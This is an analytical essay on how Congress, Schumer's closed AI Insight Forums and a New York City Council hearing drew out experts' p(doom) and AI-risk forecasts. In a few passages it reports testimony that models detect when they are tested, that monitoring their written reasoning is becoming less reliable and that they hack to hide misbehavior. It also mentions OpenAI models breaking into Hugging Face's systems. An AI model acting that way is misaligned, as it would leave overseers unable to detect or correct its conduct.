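Witnesses may also use written statements to describe who uses their products. Sam Altman's statement for the May 2023 hearing, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), describes OpenAI's customers at some length, including a landscaper with dyslexia who believed that an AI writing tool had helped him win a $260,000 contract.

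In his five-minute talk in September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo said aloud that there was a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. He said it was unclear when the companies would succeed, though his team thought it could happen "any year now". Two days later he published the text of the talk, with a link to his full written testimony.

He also had time to give reasons. He expected that people would find it harder to notice when AI systems pursue goals of their own. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their behavior in tests reveals less. Researchers have been able to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but that is becoming less reliable. Models are also getting good enough at hacking to cover up their own misbehavior.

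The 50 percent applies to automated research. He called putting AI systems in charge of building their successors "a recipe for disaster" but did not tell the senators how likely the disaster was, and a listener could easily have mistaken his figure for a p(doom). He also cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10 percent. Senators weighing that cut would want to know how likely disaster is and how much the cut would reduce the risk.

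### Questions for the record

Near the end of the May 2023 hearing, Altman said that most of the time had gone to current risks and that it was also important to discuss more capable systems. Members can return to a neglected subject through written questions for the record. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, four senators sent them. Dick Durbin and Blumenthal wrote to all three witnesses, John Kennedy to Altman and Gary Marcus, and Thom Tillis to Altman alone. The record does not list Tillis among the senators present, so the written questions also let a senator who had missed the hearing question a witness.

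Altman sent his answers on 22 June, 37 days after the hearing, and the official record came out in 2024. Kennedy had raised human extinction at the hearing, but his first written question to Altman was about the most important factors for Congress to consider when drafting AI legislation. Altman (2023) replied in *Questions for the Record* that many existing laws already applied to AI, including OpenAI's products. Another question was how AI companies should compensate people whose work trains their models. A witness with five weeks to reply can consult colleagues and lawyers, which probably makes the answers more accurate and less candid.

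The July hearing left many more questions about forecasts unresolved. For example, Bengio gave no starting probability for his hundredfold reduction in risk, and Amodei's growth rates allowed a wide range of outcomes. Blumenthal said he might send written questions, but the table of contents of the July record lists none from any senator.

Members still send witnesses written questions. At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing in May 2025, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, said "Five minutes will not suffice for me" and promised written questions, according to her office's press release, *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025). An appendix to the official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, contains Altman's responses to senators' questions.

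Publication is less certain in the House. For a June 2025 hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) only lists the questions for the record, including two sets for Adam Thierer, and says the documents "may be available upon request".

### Who reads the statements

There seems to be no study of how many members read written testimony, so the evidence comes from what they say in public. Blumenthal clearly read some testimony, because he listed Amodei's three drivers of progress in his opening remarks in July. He left out the growth rates and shortened Amodei's timeline of two to three years to two years.

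Blumenthal then quoted a story that appears only in Russell's written text. In 1933, someone asked the physicist Ernest Rutherford whether people might unlock atomic energy within 25 or 30 years. He dismissed the idea as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told the story to show how badly experts can misjudge a breakthrough, and concluded that it was better to prepare too early than too late.

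Blumenthal took from Russell's story that people had repeatedly done what others thought impossible, as with the Manhattan Project and the moon landing, and that Congress could do big things too. He did not mention Russell's doubts about larger models, which come just before the story. As chair, Blumenthal was probably among the most diligent readers in the Senate. Members less interested in AI probably took in less.

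Reporters also drew on the speeches. Bloomberg News's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quoted the phrase "alarming combination of imminence and severity", which Amodei had used aloud to introduce the medium-term risks. Maine's Press Herald reported his fear that AI could help create bioweapons "in as little as two years".

A caveat that appears only in a witness's written statement is unlikely to reach most members unless a colleague or staff member brings it up. Ranges and conditions are short enough to say aloud, but longer material, such as the derivations of Amodei's growth rates or Russell's $14 quadrillion figure, is better suited to the written statement.

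Written testimony lasts longer than a speech. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) made Russell's full text available that September, and he drew on it for his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a closed Senate forum in December.

Material deep in the printed record is harder to find. Altman mentioned the blogger Tim Boucher in his written answers, but Boucher noticed this only "much later". The May 2023 record also includes short submissions from the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the call for a pause in AI development, and from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Both appear around page 1,458, after a 1,266-page report.

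## What was gained and lost when the discussion moved behind closed doors?

When Chuck Schumer announced his AI Insight Forums in June 2023, he said that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not sufficient for AI, according to Miller. His criticism had some merit, because Blumenthal's witnesses seldom got to answer one another. In the forums, experts would talk among themselves while senators listened, and the press and public would be excluded. The reasons Schumer gave supported the first change much better than the second.

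### Why Schumer wanted something other than a hearing

Schumer thought hearings, which follow senators' questions, would not work for a subject as complex as AI. In the summer of 2023, the technology news site VentureBeat quoted him as wanting "the best of the best sitting at the table, talking to one another", with senators and their staff there to "just listen". He expected industry leaders and some skeptics to spend a whole day arguing about when and where government should step in.

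Committee boundaries were another reason for holding forums instead of hearings. Schumer and his three co-hosts, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, later wrote that AI did not fall neatly under any single committee. A committee hearing mainly reaches its own members, whereas Schumer opened the forums to all 100 senators.

Neither reason required secrecy. The Senate already had a setting for material that could help an enemy. It had held three educational briefings on AI that summer, and the last was its first classified briefing on the subject for all senators. The forums were not classified, and many guests described them to reporters afterwards under their own names.

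The argument for closed doors was that people speak more frankly without an audience. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who later attended the second forum, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they don't have to stick to public talking points, but that "there's no accountability for what's said".

### What the public knows about the first forum

The first forum took place on 13 September 2023. Axios obtained the schedule, which set aside at least six hours and described a "dialogue between experts". Only the four hosts could question the 22 guests. Other senators could submit written questions but could not speak. Schumer said over 60 senators attended, and Miller said more than 65.

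The Senate published no transcript, so what outsiders know comes from the hosts' statements, guests who talked to the press, and leaks. Schumer's side is the best documented. In his prepared welcome, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he said that Congress needed skeptics from outside the industry, such as labor and civil rights groups, and skeptics from inside it with technical experience. He meant people who were skeptical of AI, and did not say that the forum also needed people who were skeptical of the warnings about AI.

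Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that every hand had gone up (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). This became the best-known fact about the meeting, and he repeated it at the start of the second forum. Venkatasubramanian thought the show of hands was useful because it moved the discussion on to what government should do and how.

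The question was so broad, however, that a supporter of licensing and a supporter of minor changes to existing law could both say yes. Some guests wanted a new AI agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Axios had reported that Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, would tell senators to examine existing laws before passing new ones. Miller reports that how to regulate was the biggest point of tension, but there is no public tally of who took which side.

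Schumer mentioned "doomsday scenarios" twice in his remarks to reporters. He did not say who had raised them, how likely the speakers thought the scenarios were, or whether anyone had disagreed. Reporters learned that Musk had spoken of risks to civilization, but not whether Zuckerberg or Huang had answered him. This was perhaps the most prominent group ever to discuss AI with the Senate, and the public cannot tell whether its members argued about catastrophic risk.

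Schumer said that "one person" had called for $32 billion for AI innovation. The hosts' roadmap of May 2024 recommended spending at least that much each year on AI research outside defense, and attributed the figure to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal body. Eric Schmidt had chaired that commission and was at the first forum, so he may have been the person Schumer meant. A hearing transcript would have named the speaker and recorded any objection from another witness alongside the proposal.

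### The objections and the replies

Elizabeth Warren complained partly about senators' access. At a hearing, they can ask executives tough questions, sometimes under oath, and she told the Washington Examiner that "none of that is in this setup", which was true of the first forum. She added that if billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. Hawley expected the executives to explain how regulation could benefit them most, and said he had no interest in that.

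Civil society groups objected to the secrecy and to the guest list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries' AI policies, had already written to Schumer in June about the earlier closed briefings. It argued that the public should have a record of any risks senators had identified in AI systems. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, wanted more organizations representing Black, brown, disabled and queer people. More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote that companies were doing most of the talking. Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, complained more generally that the government was limiting who took part in the discussion.

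The hosts mostly answered the complaint about the guests. Schumer called the group "balanced and diverse", and Rounds and Young defended the list in similar terms. Rounds also told reporters that Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, had been "very supportive", according to Communications Daily (2023). Young came closer to answering the complaint about process, saying the forums would let senators explore many topics in depth while the committees stayed in charge of any legislation.

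That is a reasonable defense, because the forums did not replace hearings. Three Senate committees held hearings on AI in the same week. Blumenthal, who chaired one of them, saw no conflict between the forums and the hearings, and said he had met Microsoft's Brad Smith privately before Smith testified. Warren's objection would have been stronger if executives had faced senators only at the forums. It still applies to what was said there, since senators could not use a later hearing to test claims that nobody had written down.

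Some senators found the day useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had "kind of expected it to be a nothingburger" but had learned a lot and was glad she went. Because she was not a host, her account is some evidence that senators learned about AI, though she did not say whether she had learned why the experts disagreed.

### Two hours for sixteen guests

Later forums were shorter but had almost as many guests. The table divides the time available by the number of guests, as if no senator spoke, so its figures are generous.

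| Meeting | Length | Guests | Average time per guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forum, 13 September 2023 | 6 hours | 22 | 16 minutes |
| Second forum, 24 October 2023 | 3 hours | 21 | 9 minutes |
| Fourth forum, 1 November 2023 | 2 hours | 16 | 7.5 minutes |
| Eighth forum, 6 December 2023 | 2 hours | 17 | 7 minutes |
| Sanders's briefing, 16 September 2026 | 1 hour | 3 | 20 minutes |

In the earlier example of an ordinary hearing, each of the four witnesses spoke for about 16 minutes. Most of the forums therefore gave each expert less than half that time. Schumer had wanted to avoid the rush of the five-minute rule, but he largely recreated it by inviting so many people.

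Some guests wanted to discuss more than they could. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant at the fourth forum, thought the discussion of AI in banking had dwelt on its benefits, and wanted to talk about the effect of biased algorithms on communities of color. She told Miller that "there just wasn't enough time for me to raise my hand again". Margaret Mitchell replied "EVERYTHING" when asked what else she would have liked to discuss.

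Without time limits, the people most willing to keep talking tend to get the most time. Hoan Ton-That of Clearview AI spoke for a large share of the same forum, partly because guests could speak more freely than at a hearing and partly because facial recognition was a big topic. He described Ukraine's use of his software to identify Russian soldiers. A labor leader answered that employers and others had used facial recognition to watch workers and unmask protesters. The loose format produced a direct reply, which a hearing often does not, but it also let one guest talk at length while Harrison waited.

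The fifth forum, on elections, also included a real exchange. With an Adobe executive present, Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League brought up reports that Adobe had been selling AI-generated images of the war in Gaza. Adobe had labeled the images as synthetic when it licensed them. Eisenstat argued that a label does not stop the harm once a picture starts to spread, which challenged the core of Adobe's case for labeling.

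On other subjects the calm surprised people. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation had expected the sixth forum to split over open models, which anyone can download and modify, because some of the big AI laboratories had publicly called them a security risk. The argument never became heated. None of those laboratories was among the 16 guests, which is a simpler explanation for the calm than the closed doors.

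Guests called the second forum civil and thoughtful, although it included two men with sharply opposed views of AI risk. Max Tegmark had helped write the open letter calling for a pause. The investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto a week before the forum that, in Miller's words, "appeared to equate AI regulation with murder". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that tension over regulation was "very visible in the room" but did not seem insurmountable. What Tegmark and Andreessen said to each other, if anything, is not public.

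### Who heard the argument

A private discussion can still inform legislators if they attend, but most senators did not attend the forums after the first. Miller's lists of senators, other than the hosts, who attended at least part of the fifth to ninth forums contain 15 names. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana was the only Republican among them. Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla attended the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, which makes six senators with the four hosts.

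Staff also attended and could report to their senators. But senators who miss a hearing can watch the recording or read the transcript, whereas at least 94 senators have only other people's summaries of this discussion, the fullest the Senate had held on catastrophe up to then.

The public can still read written statements from Tegmark (2023, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*) and other guests on Schumer's Senate website. After the meeting, Tegmark told a reporter that Congress was moving too slowly on existential risks, though he was grateful for the bipartisan spirit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

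These statements record what each expert thought before the discussion. They do not record what happened when one expert challenged another, which Schumer had designed the forums to encourage. A hearing leaves a public record of both, though the exchanges between experts are often thin.

### The roadmap and the shadow report

The nine forums had hosted 165 guests by December 2023, and Fortune (2023) described the forums as a rare instance of bipartisan agreement. In May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap for the Senate's committees and the closest thing to an official record of what the forums concluded.

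On long-term risk, the Senate AI Working Group wrote that there was significant uncertainty about whether general-purpose systems would reach AGI, and no wide agreement on what AGI meant or how to tell when it had arrived. It encouraged the relevant committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely it was and how large the risks would be, and base policy on the results. It also noted that experts had proposed several ways to decide which systems needed rules, including by the computing power used in training and by what people use a system for. The group asked committees to consider an approach based on capabilities.

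This was fair but incomplete, and more than most hearings achieved. The hosts attributed no forecast to anyone and gave no range, although Schumer had asked the guests at the eighth forum for their probabilities of disaster and received answers from zero into double digits. They reported the uncertainty but not the disagreement. Suppose ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at zero and ten put it at 20 percent, while another twenty all say it lies somewhere between zero and 20 percent and they cannot be more exact. Both groups are uncertain overall, but a committee facing the first group should ask the two camps what each knows that the other does not. The second group has no camps to question, so the committee would do better to pay for research.

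The roadmap returned the disagreement to the committees, where Schumer had started. The committees had no record of the argument in the forums, so they could not continue it from where it had left off. At Blumenthal's hearing four months later, AGI timelines again came up only at the end.

Civil society groups, including Accountable Tech and the AI Now Institute, replied the same month with a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They argued that the closed process had given the largest companies too much influence, and that the roadmap promised generous public funding for AI but little enforceable protection for workers, consumers and civil rights. They had a point about the imbalance, since the roadmap specified a sum for research and mostly left the rest for committees to consider or explore. But the groups focused largely on harms AI was already causing, so the shadow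 report did little to address catastrophic risk either.

### Three speakers and no opponent

Bernie Sanders, who had seen nothing wrong with the first forum, held a closed meeting of his own three years later. By then he was the Senate's leading advocate of stopping advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported on 3 September 2026 that he wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development.

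Sanders's invitation to other senators mentioned Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who had just quit Anthropic because he thought neither company took the dangers seriously. Sanders wrote that "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The briefing ran from 4 to 5 p.m. on 16 September. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stan noted beforehand that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

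The 2026 format improved on the 2023 forums in one way, since three speakers could each have 20 minutes. But it gave up the forums' main idea, which was to include guests who would contradict one another. In 2026 any contradiction had to come from the senators, who were hearing from a Nobel laureate and two specialists.

The speakers' alarm was also public knowledge. In the spring Sanders had held a livestreamed public discussion with Tegmark and three other scientists, some of them Chinese. All four agreed that Hinton was not exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and Tegmark's own figure was higher, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. Sanders said there that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. He may not have considered the eighth forum serious, or he may have forgotten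 it, since only six senators attended and nobody recorded it.

The most likely benefit of holding the September briefing in private was that senators could attend more easily. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, reported that the audience at the public event was largely congressional staff and progressive activists. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had attacked Sanders for inviting foreigners "to tell the United States how to regulate AI". A Republican senator might well prefer to hear Hinton without being photographed beside Sanders. Fox Business called the briefing bipartisan, but there seems to be no public count of who attended, so it is impossible to say whether many Republican senators came.

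### How the unpersuaded responded

Accounts of the briefing come from the speakers. As he left, Hinton said that Congress had "a year maybe" to set limits, according to *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026), in the Greek edition of HuffPost. Tegmark wanted a regulator for AI like the one for drugs and believed that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). But a speaker is not the best judge of whether he has persuaded his audience. No senator seems to have publicly described arguing with the three, so we don't know whether any of them did.

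The opposition on the public record came from the Senate floor on the same day. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a way to shut down dangerous systems. A single objection blocks such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called this the latest of several failed attempts to move AI legislation. Nothing connects Paul's objection to the briefing, which he may not have attended, but he and Kennedy both acted in public and under their own names.

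Hinton's reported views on the same idea show why a transcript would help. According to an automatically generated summary of Fourlis's article, he recommended laws requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reported that he told CNN that week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run. He could easily believe both if he thinks a switch would help for a few years. A senator deciding how to vote on Kennedy's bill would want to know whether he said so in the room.

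The briefing did not change the Senate's position much either, and one hour with three scientists could hardly have done so. The day before, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump opposed regulation. A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented their bill to ban superintelligence and establish a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Separate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

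### Franker, or only harder to check?

If closed doors made experts franker, some should have said things in private that they avoided in public. Miller's accounts of the nine forums, based on interviews with many guests, contain no clear example. The guests who complained about Adobe and about military spending repeated their complaints to her under their own names. The closest is the round of probabilities at the eighth forum, but Malo Bourgon, who gave a double-digit figure there, was willing to discuss it with her.

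This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who said something embarrassing in the room would be the least likely to repeat it to the press. Company executives had the most to lose from candor, and the least is known about what they said. The case for secrecy therefore can be neither confirmed nor ruled out, and the senators who relied on it could not show the public that it was true.

The public record suggests that witnesses could be candid without closed doors. William Saunders told the Senate at an open hearing that he saw a 10 percent chance of something catastrophic, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave his estimate of a 50 percent chance of automated AI research at another. The forums probably gained some direct exchanges between guests, mostly because guests could talk to one another, while secrecy mainly reduced the evidence of what they said.

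Legislators can also have informal discussions without secrecy. In 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and people who were introducing AI at large companies. The event was low-key, but a news article that Rep. Min's office republished records who raised which issues. For example, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, brought up the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran.

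## What happens when a whole panel is asked how likely catastrophe is?

Senators at Blumenthal's hearings seldom asked how likely a catastrophe was, and few witnesses volunteered a number. Schumer did ask on 6 December 2023, when he opened the eighth AI Insight Forum by requesting that all 17 guests give their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for AGI in thirty seconds or less each. That takes about eight and a half minutes in total, so there is time to ask even a large panel.

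Legislators have since put similar questions to a whole panel at least twice. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked participants at a House roundtable in April 2026, and Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of four AI companies in October 2026.

### Who had thirty seconds

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) gave the first hour of the forum to long-term risks and the second to solutions. According to Miller, the room was more crowded than usual, though only two senators came besides the four hosts. The table groups the guests on Miller's list by the position they held at the time.

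| Position | Guests |
|---|---|
| AI and robotics companies | Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Mądry (OpenAI), Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics), Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop) |
| Investors in AI | Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Andrew Ng (AI Fund) |
| Universities and their research centers | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Renée Cummings (Virginia), Alexander Titus (Southern California), Huey-Meei Chang (Georgetown) |
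| Think tanks and nonprofits | Malo Bourgon (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Hodan Omaar (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation), Janet Haven (Data & Society), Okezue Bell (Fidutam) |
| Labor | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO Technology Institute) |
| Scientific consultancy | Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific) |

This group was likely to disagree, since Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter and Casado was a partner at Marc Andreessen's firm. Blumenthal's July panel had included nobody who doubted the danger, but this one evidently included several people who did.

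Schumer's prepared remarks mentioned "existential risk and doomsday scenarios" without saying what would count as one. He gave two examples of what people feared: that AI might make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, and that it might surpass the smartest humans. A system well short of AGI might help a terrorist make a pathogen, so a guest who took the question to be about AGI could reasonably leave that case out. Schumer also asked whether other countries would copy American limits on AI, which affects how much any limits would reduce the risk. He said he wanted to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms", but a guest with thirty seconds had to decide alone what the question meant.

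### A number, some zeros and two refusals

Miller reports only three guests' replies by name. Some participants told her it was "surreal" to hear p(doom) discussed in the Senate at all.

Bourgon, whose figure was in the double digits, told Miller that he did not find it useful to pin down an exact number. He said the chance was unacceptably high whether it was a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) or Russian roulette (about 17 percent). His advice would be the same in each case, which makes sense if the downsides of preventing a catastrophe are very small compared with those of suffering one. A senator who feared that slowing AI would delay new medicines might still want to know whether Bourgon meant 17 percent or 50.

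Bourgon's written statement gave the senators the argument behind his spoken number. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, explained that guests could submit up to five pages, and that he had used his to argue why we should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. One of his main points in the room was that these systems would differ from earlier technology, so the approach of the past fifty years would not work for them. People who say that we should "expect" something usually think it more likely than not, so "double digits" may have understated his view. The copy on Schumer's website (Bourgon, 2023, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*) is dated 29 November, so the senators and their staff could have read his reasons before they heard his number.

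Other guests said zero. The public knows about them mainly from Russell, who told Miller that "a number of people" had given that answer. He said it "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest, either as an employee of an AI company or as an investor in one. He was disappointed that interests seemed to dictate beliefs, and a little surprised that senators had invited such people to a discussion of extreme risk.

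This report comes from one participant, Russell, who was a party to the dispute. He named no one, and the guests he meant have not confirmed it. An answer of zero from some of the six industry guests would be surprising. Kaplan, for example, had co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, who had warned the Senate about autonomous AI that summer. "Almost perfectly" allows for an exception or two, but two exceptions would be a third of the group.

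Even if Russell remembered the pattern correctly, it has more than one explanation. People may believe whatever suits their income, and those who already think AI is safe may be more willing to invest in it or build it. A skeptic could apply the same reasoning to Bourgon, whose institute exists to study the danger. If the senators had left out everyone with a financial interest, they might have heard no estimates of zero and concluded that informed people all saw a serious risk.

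Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that the threat of doom "is not a probability, it's a decision problem", because the senators were not trying to predict the weather and could affect what happened. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what Congress does, so an expert who gives Congress a single number has already made a guess about what it will do.

Russell was right about the single number, but senators choosing between two bills would still need to know the chance of catastrophe under each. His objection therefore applies more to Schumer's wording than to asking experts for estimates.

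Omaar did not give a number either. She told Miller that her range for AGI was about the same as for other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. In effect, she was saying "very low" and giving a reason. The comparison is debatable. Physicists could answer the black hole fear by pointing out that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions in nature for billions of years without harm. No similar record exists for machines smarter than people, though Omaar might reply that no such machines exist. Bourgon and Omaar could have had a useful argument about who bears the burden of proof, but they would have needed more than a minute for it.

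### What the divide was about

The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported a clear divide among the guests on the extent of the risks. According to attendees, some were more convinced that AGI threatened humanity's existence, while others doubted that AGI would exist in the near term. A guest could hold both positions, thinking AGI extremely dangerous but several decades away.

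Miller's sources described a different dispute, over whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario. Many guests thought that AGI was possible and would come soon. Bell, whose organization Fidutam works on the responsible use of technology, thought that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into existential risks, so dealing with near-term harms would also reduce the long-term danger. Schumer had asked for a p(doom) for AGI, which did not cover Bell's scenario, so a guest who shared Bell's view could have given a low number and still been concerned.

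Russell told Miller that people were entitled to be skeptical about the risk if they knew how to control such systems, but nobody in the room claimed to know that, and many said there was no risk. This is a good reply to someone who puts the risk at zero while expecting AGI soon. It works less well against someone who puts it at zero because they expect AGI in eighty years, since they could say that there is plenty of time to find a solution.

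Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points on which he thought "we can all agree". The last was that research on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was key to decreasing existential risk. A guest who had truly meant zero could not agree with that, since there would be no risk to decrease. Schumer did not mention how far apart the answers had been. Like Blumenthal in his July summary, he described more agreement than the guests had expressed, although his text may have been written before the meeting.

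Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach to the subject than many experts. Young, his co-host, said it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", but there were many gradations in between. He wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them.

### How the same beliefs produce 10 percent and zero

Suppose a guest at the forum put the chance of AGI at 5 percent by 2033 and 50 percent by 2100. The guest also believed that if AGI arrived and governments had made no new rules, there was a 20 percent chance that people would permanently lose control of it, whenever it came. Loss of control would lead to human extinction in one case out of five. Strict rules would cut the chance of losing control to a tenth. The guest's honest p(doom) would depend on what period the question covered, whether "doom" meant loss of control or only extinction,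 and what rules the question assumed.

| What the guest takes the question to mean | Calculation | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control by 2100, no new rules | 50% × 20% | 10% |
| Permanent loss of control by 2033, no new rules | 5% × 20% | 1% |
| Human extinction by 2033, no new rules | 1% × 20% | 0.2% |
| Human extinction by 2033, strict rules | 0.2% × 10% | 0.02% |

The largest answer is 500 times the smallest, although the guest's beliefs are the same in every row. Bringing the date forward divides the answer by ten, counting only extinction divides it by five, and assuming strict rules divides it by ten again. With thirty seconds to answer, most people would say "basically zero" rather than "0.02 percent", and a listener would write down 0.

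Two guests with the same beliefs about AI risk could have answered "10 percent" and "zero" because they had different outcomes, dates or policy assumptions in mind. A senator could not have told this from a real disagreement without asking each guest about all three.

P(hope) was no clearer than p(doom). Some people would take it to mean the chance of anything other than doom, so a guest who put p(doom) at 10 percent would put p(hope) at 90 percent. Others would take it to mean the chance that AGI arrives and goes well. The same guest would put the chance of that happening by 2100 at 40 percent, because AGI doesn't arrive by then in half of the cases and goes badly in another 10 percent. Miller's account doesn't include any guest's p(hope).

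Omaar and Bourgon would almost certainly still have disagreed if Schumer had defined his terms. But some of the range from zero to double digits may have come from the wording of the question, and it is impossible to tell how much from the answers alone.

### A question that almost anyone could answer yes

Crane asked his question at the House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April 2026. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model it was limiting to selected customers because it could break into computer systems, and many members were worried about it. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report reprinted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, Crane said he recognized that AI was not going away. He then asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

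Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar had worked in 2023, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the federal government should fund AI safety research seriously because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

Crane had asked about the faintest possibility, and Atkinson answered with what he expected. The guest in the example above, who gives loss of control a 10 percent chance this century, could truthfully say yes to Crane and then repeat Atkinson's sentence. So could someone who put the chance at 30 percent, because most people say "I don't think it will" about anything less likely than not. Atkinson probably meant a much lower figure, but his support for safety research suggests he did not mean zero.

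Crane also invited anyone to speak, while Schumer had asked everyone. An open invitation lets panelists stay silent, and silence can mean that they agree with the last speaker, have no view or would rather not be quoted. The article reports that the panelists described AI's growing capabilities and urged lawmakers to be thoughtful and well informed. Atkinson's is the only direct answer it gives. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned that the country risked losing its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security.

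The members made the boldest forecasts. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was optimistic that AI could cure diseases but did not trust Congress to put sensible limits on it. If Congress failed, he said, "we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire". Min feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people in members' districts. Frost's forecast included a date and a condition, which is more than Crane's question asked the experts for.

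### Odds from former insiders

On 5 October 2026, five days after Hawley's hearing in the Senate, the New York City Council considered ten AI bills in its first Committee of the Whole, a hearing of all 51 members, since 2022. Unlike Hawley, Menin heard from both critics of the AI companies and people who spoke for them. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent staff, while SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena and Menin planned to go to court.

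Three former researchers testified. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, came voluntarily. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon said that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Her article gives no such figure for Kokotajlo, who had given the Senate his odds on automated AI research the week before.

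Coxon's forecast is clearer than most because it has a definite outcome and a stated policy assumption, though it has no date and he gave no probability for extinction itself. His "more likely than not" could be compatible with Turner's one in three, because it is unclear whether Turner's figure, as reported, assumes the current path. Suppose someone thinks the chance of losing control is 55 percent on the current path and 5 percent if governments change course, and that there is a 40 percent chance they will. Their overall estimate would be 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 5, or 35 percent, so they could agree with both men.

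### No odds from the companies

The company staff sat on a panel of their own. Before the hearing, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed them as Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and three policy officials, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Shane Cahill of Meta and Alice Friend of Google. Menin asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", which could mean the probability of the worst case or how many people would die in it.

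Stan reported that none of the four companies' staff could put a number on the likelihood of catastrophe. According to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*, Cahill said he did not have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him. Menin replied that being unable to quantify the risk was "troubling at best".

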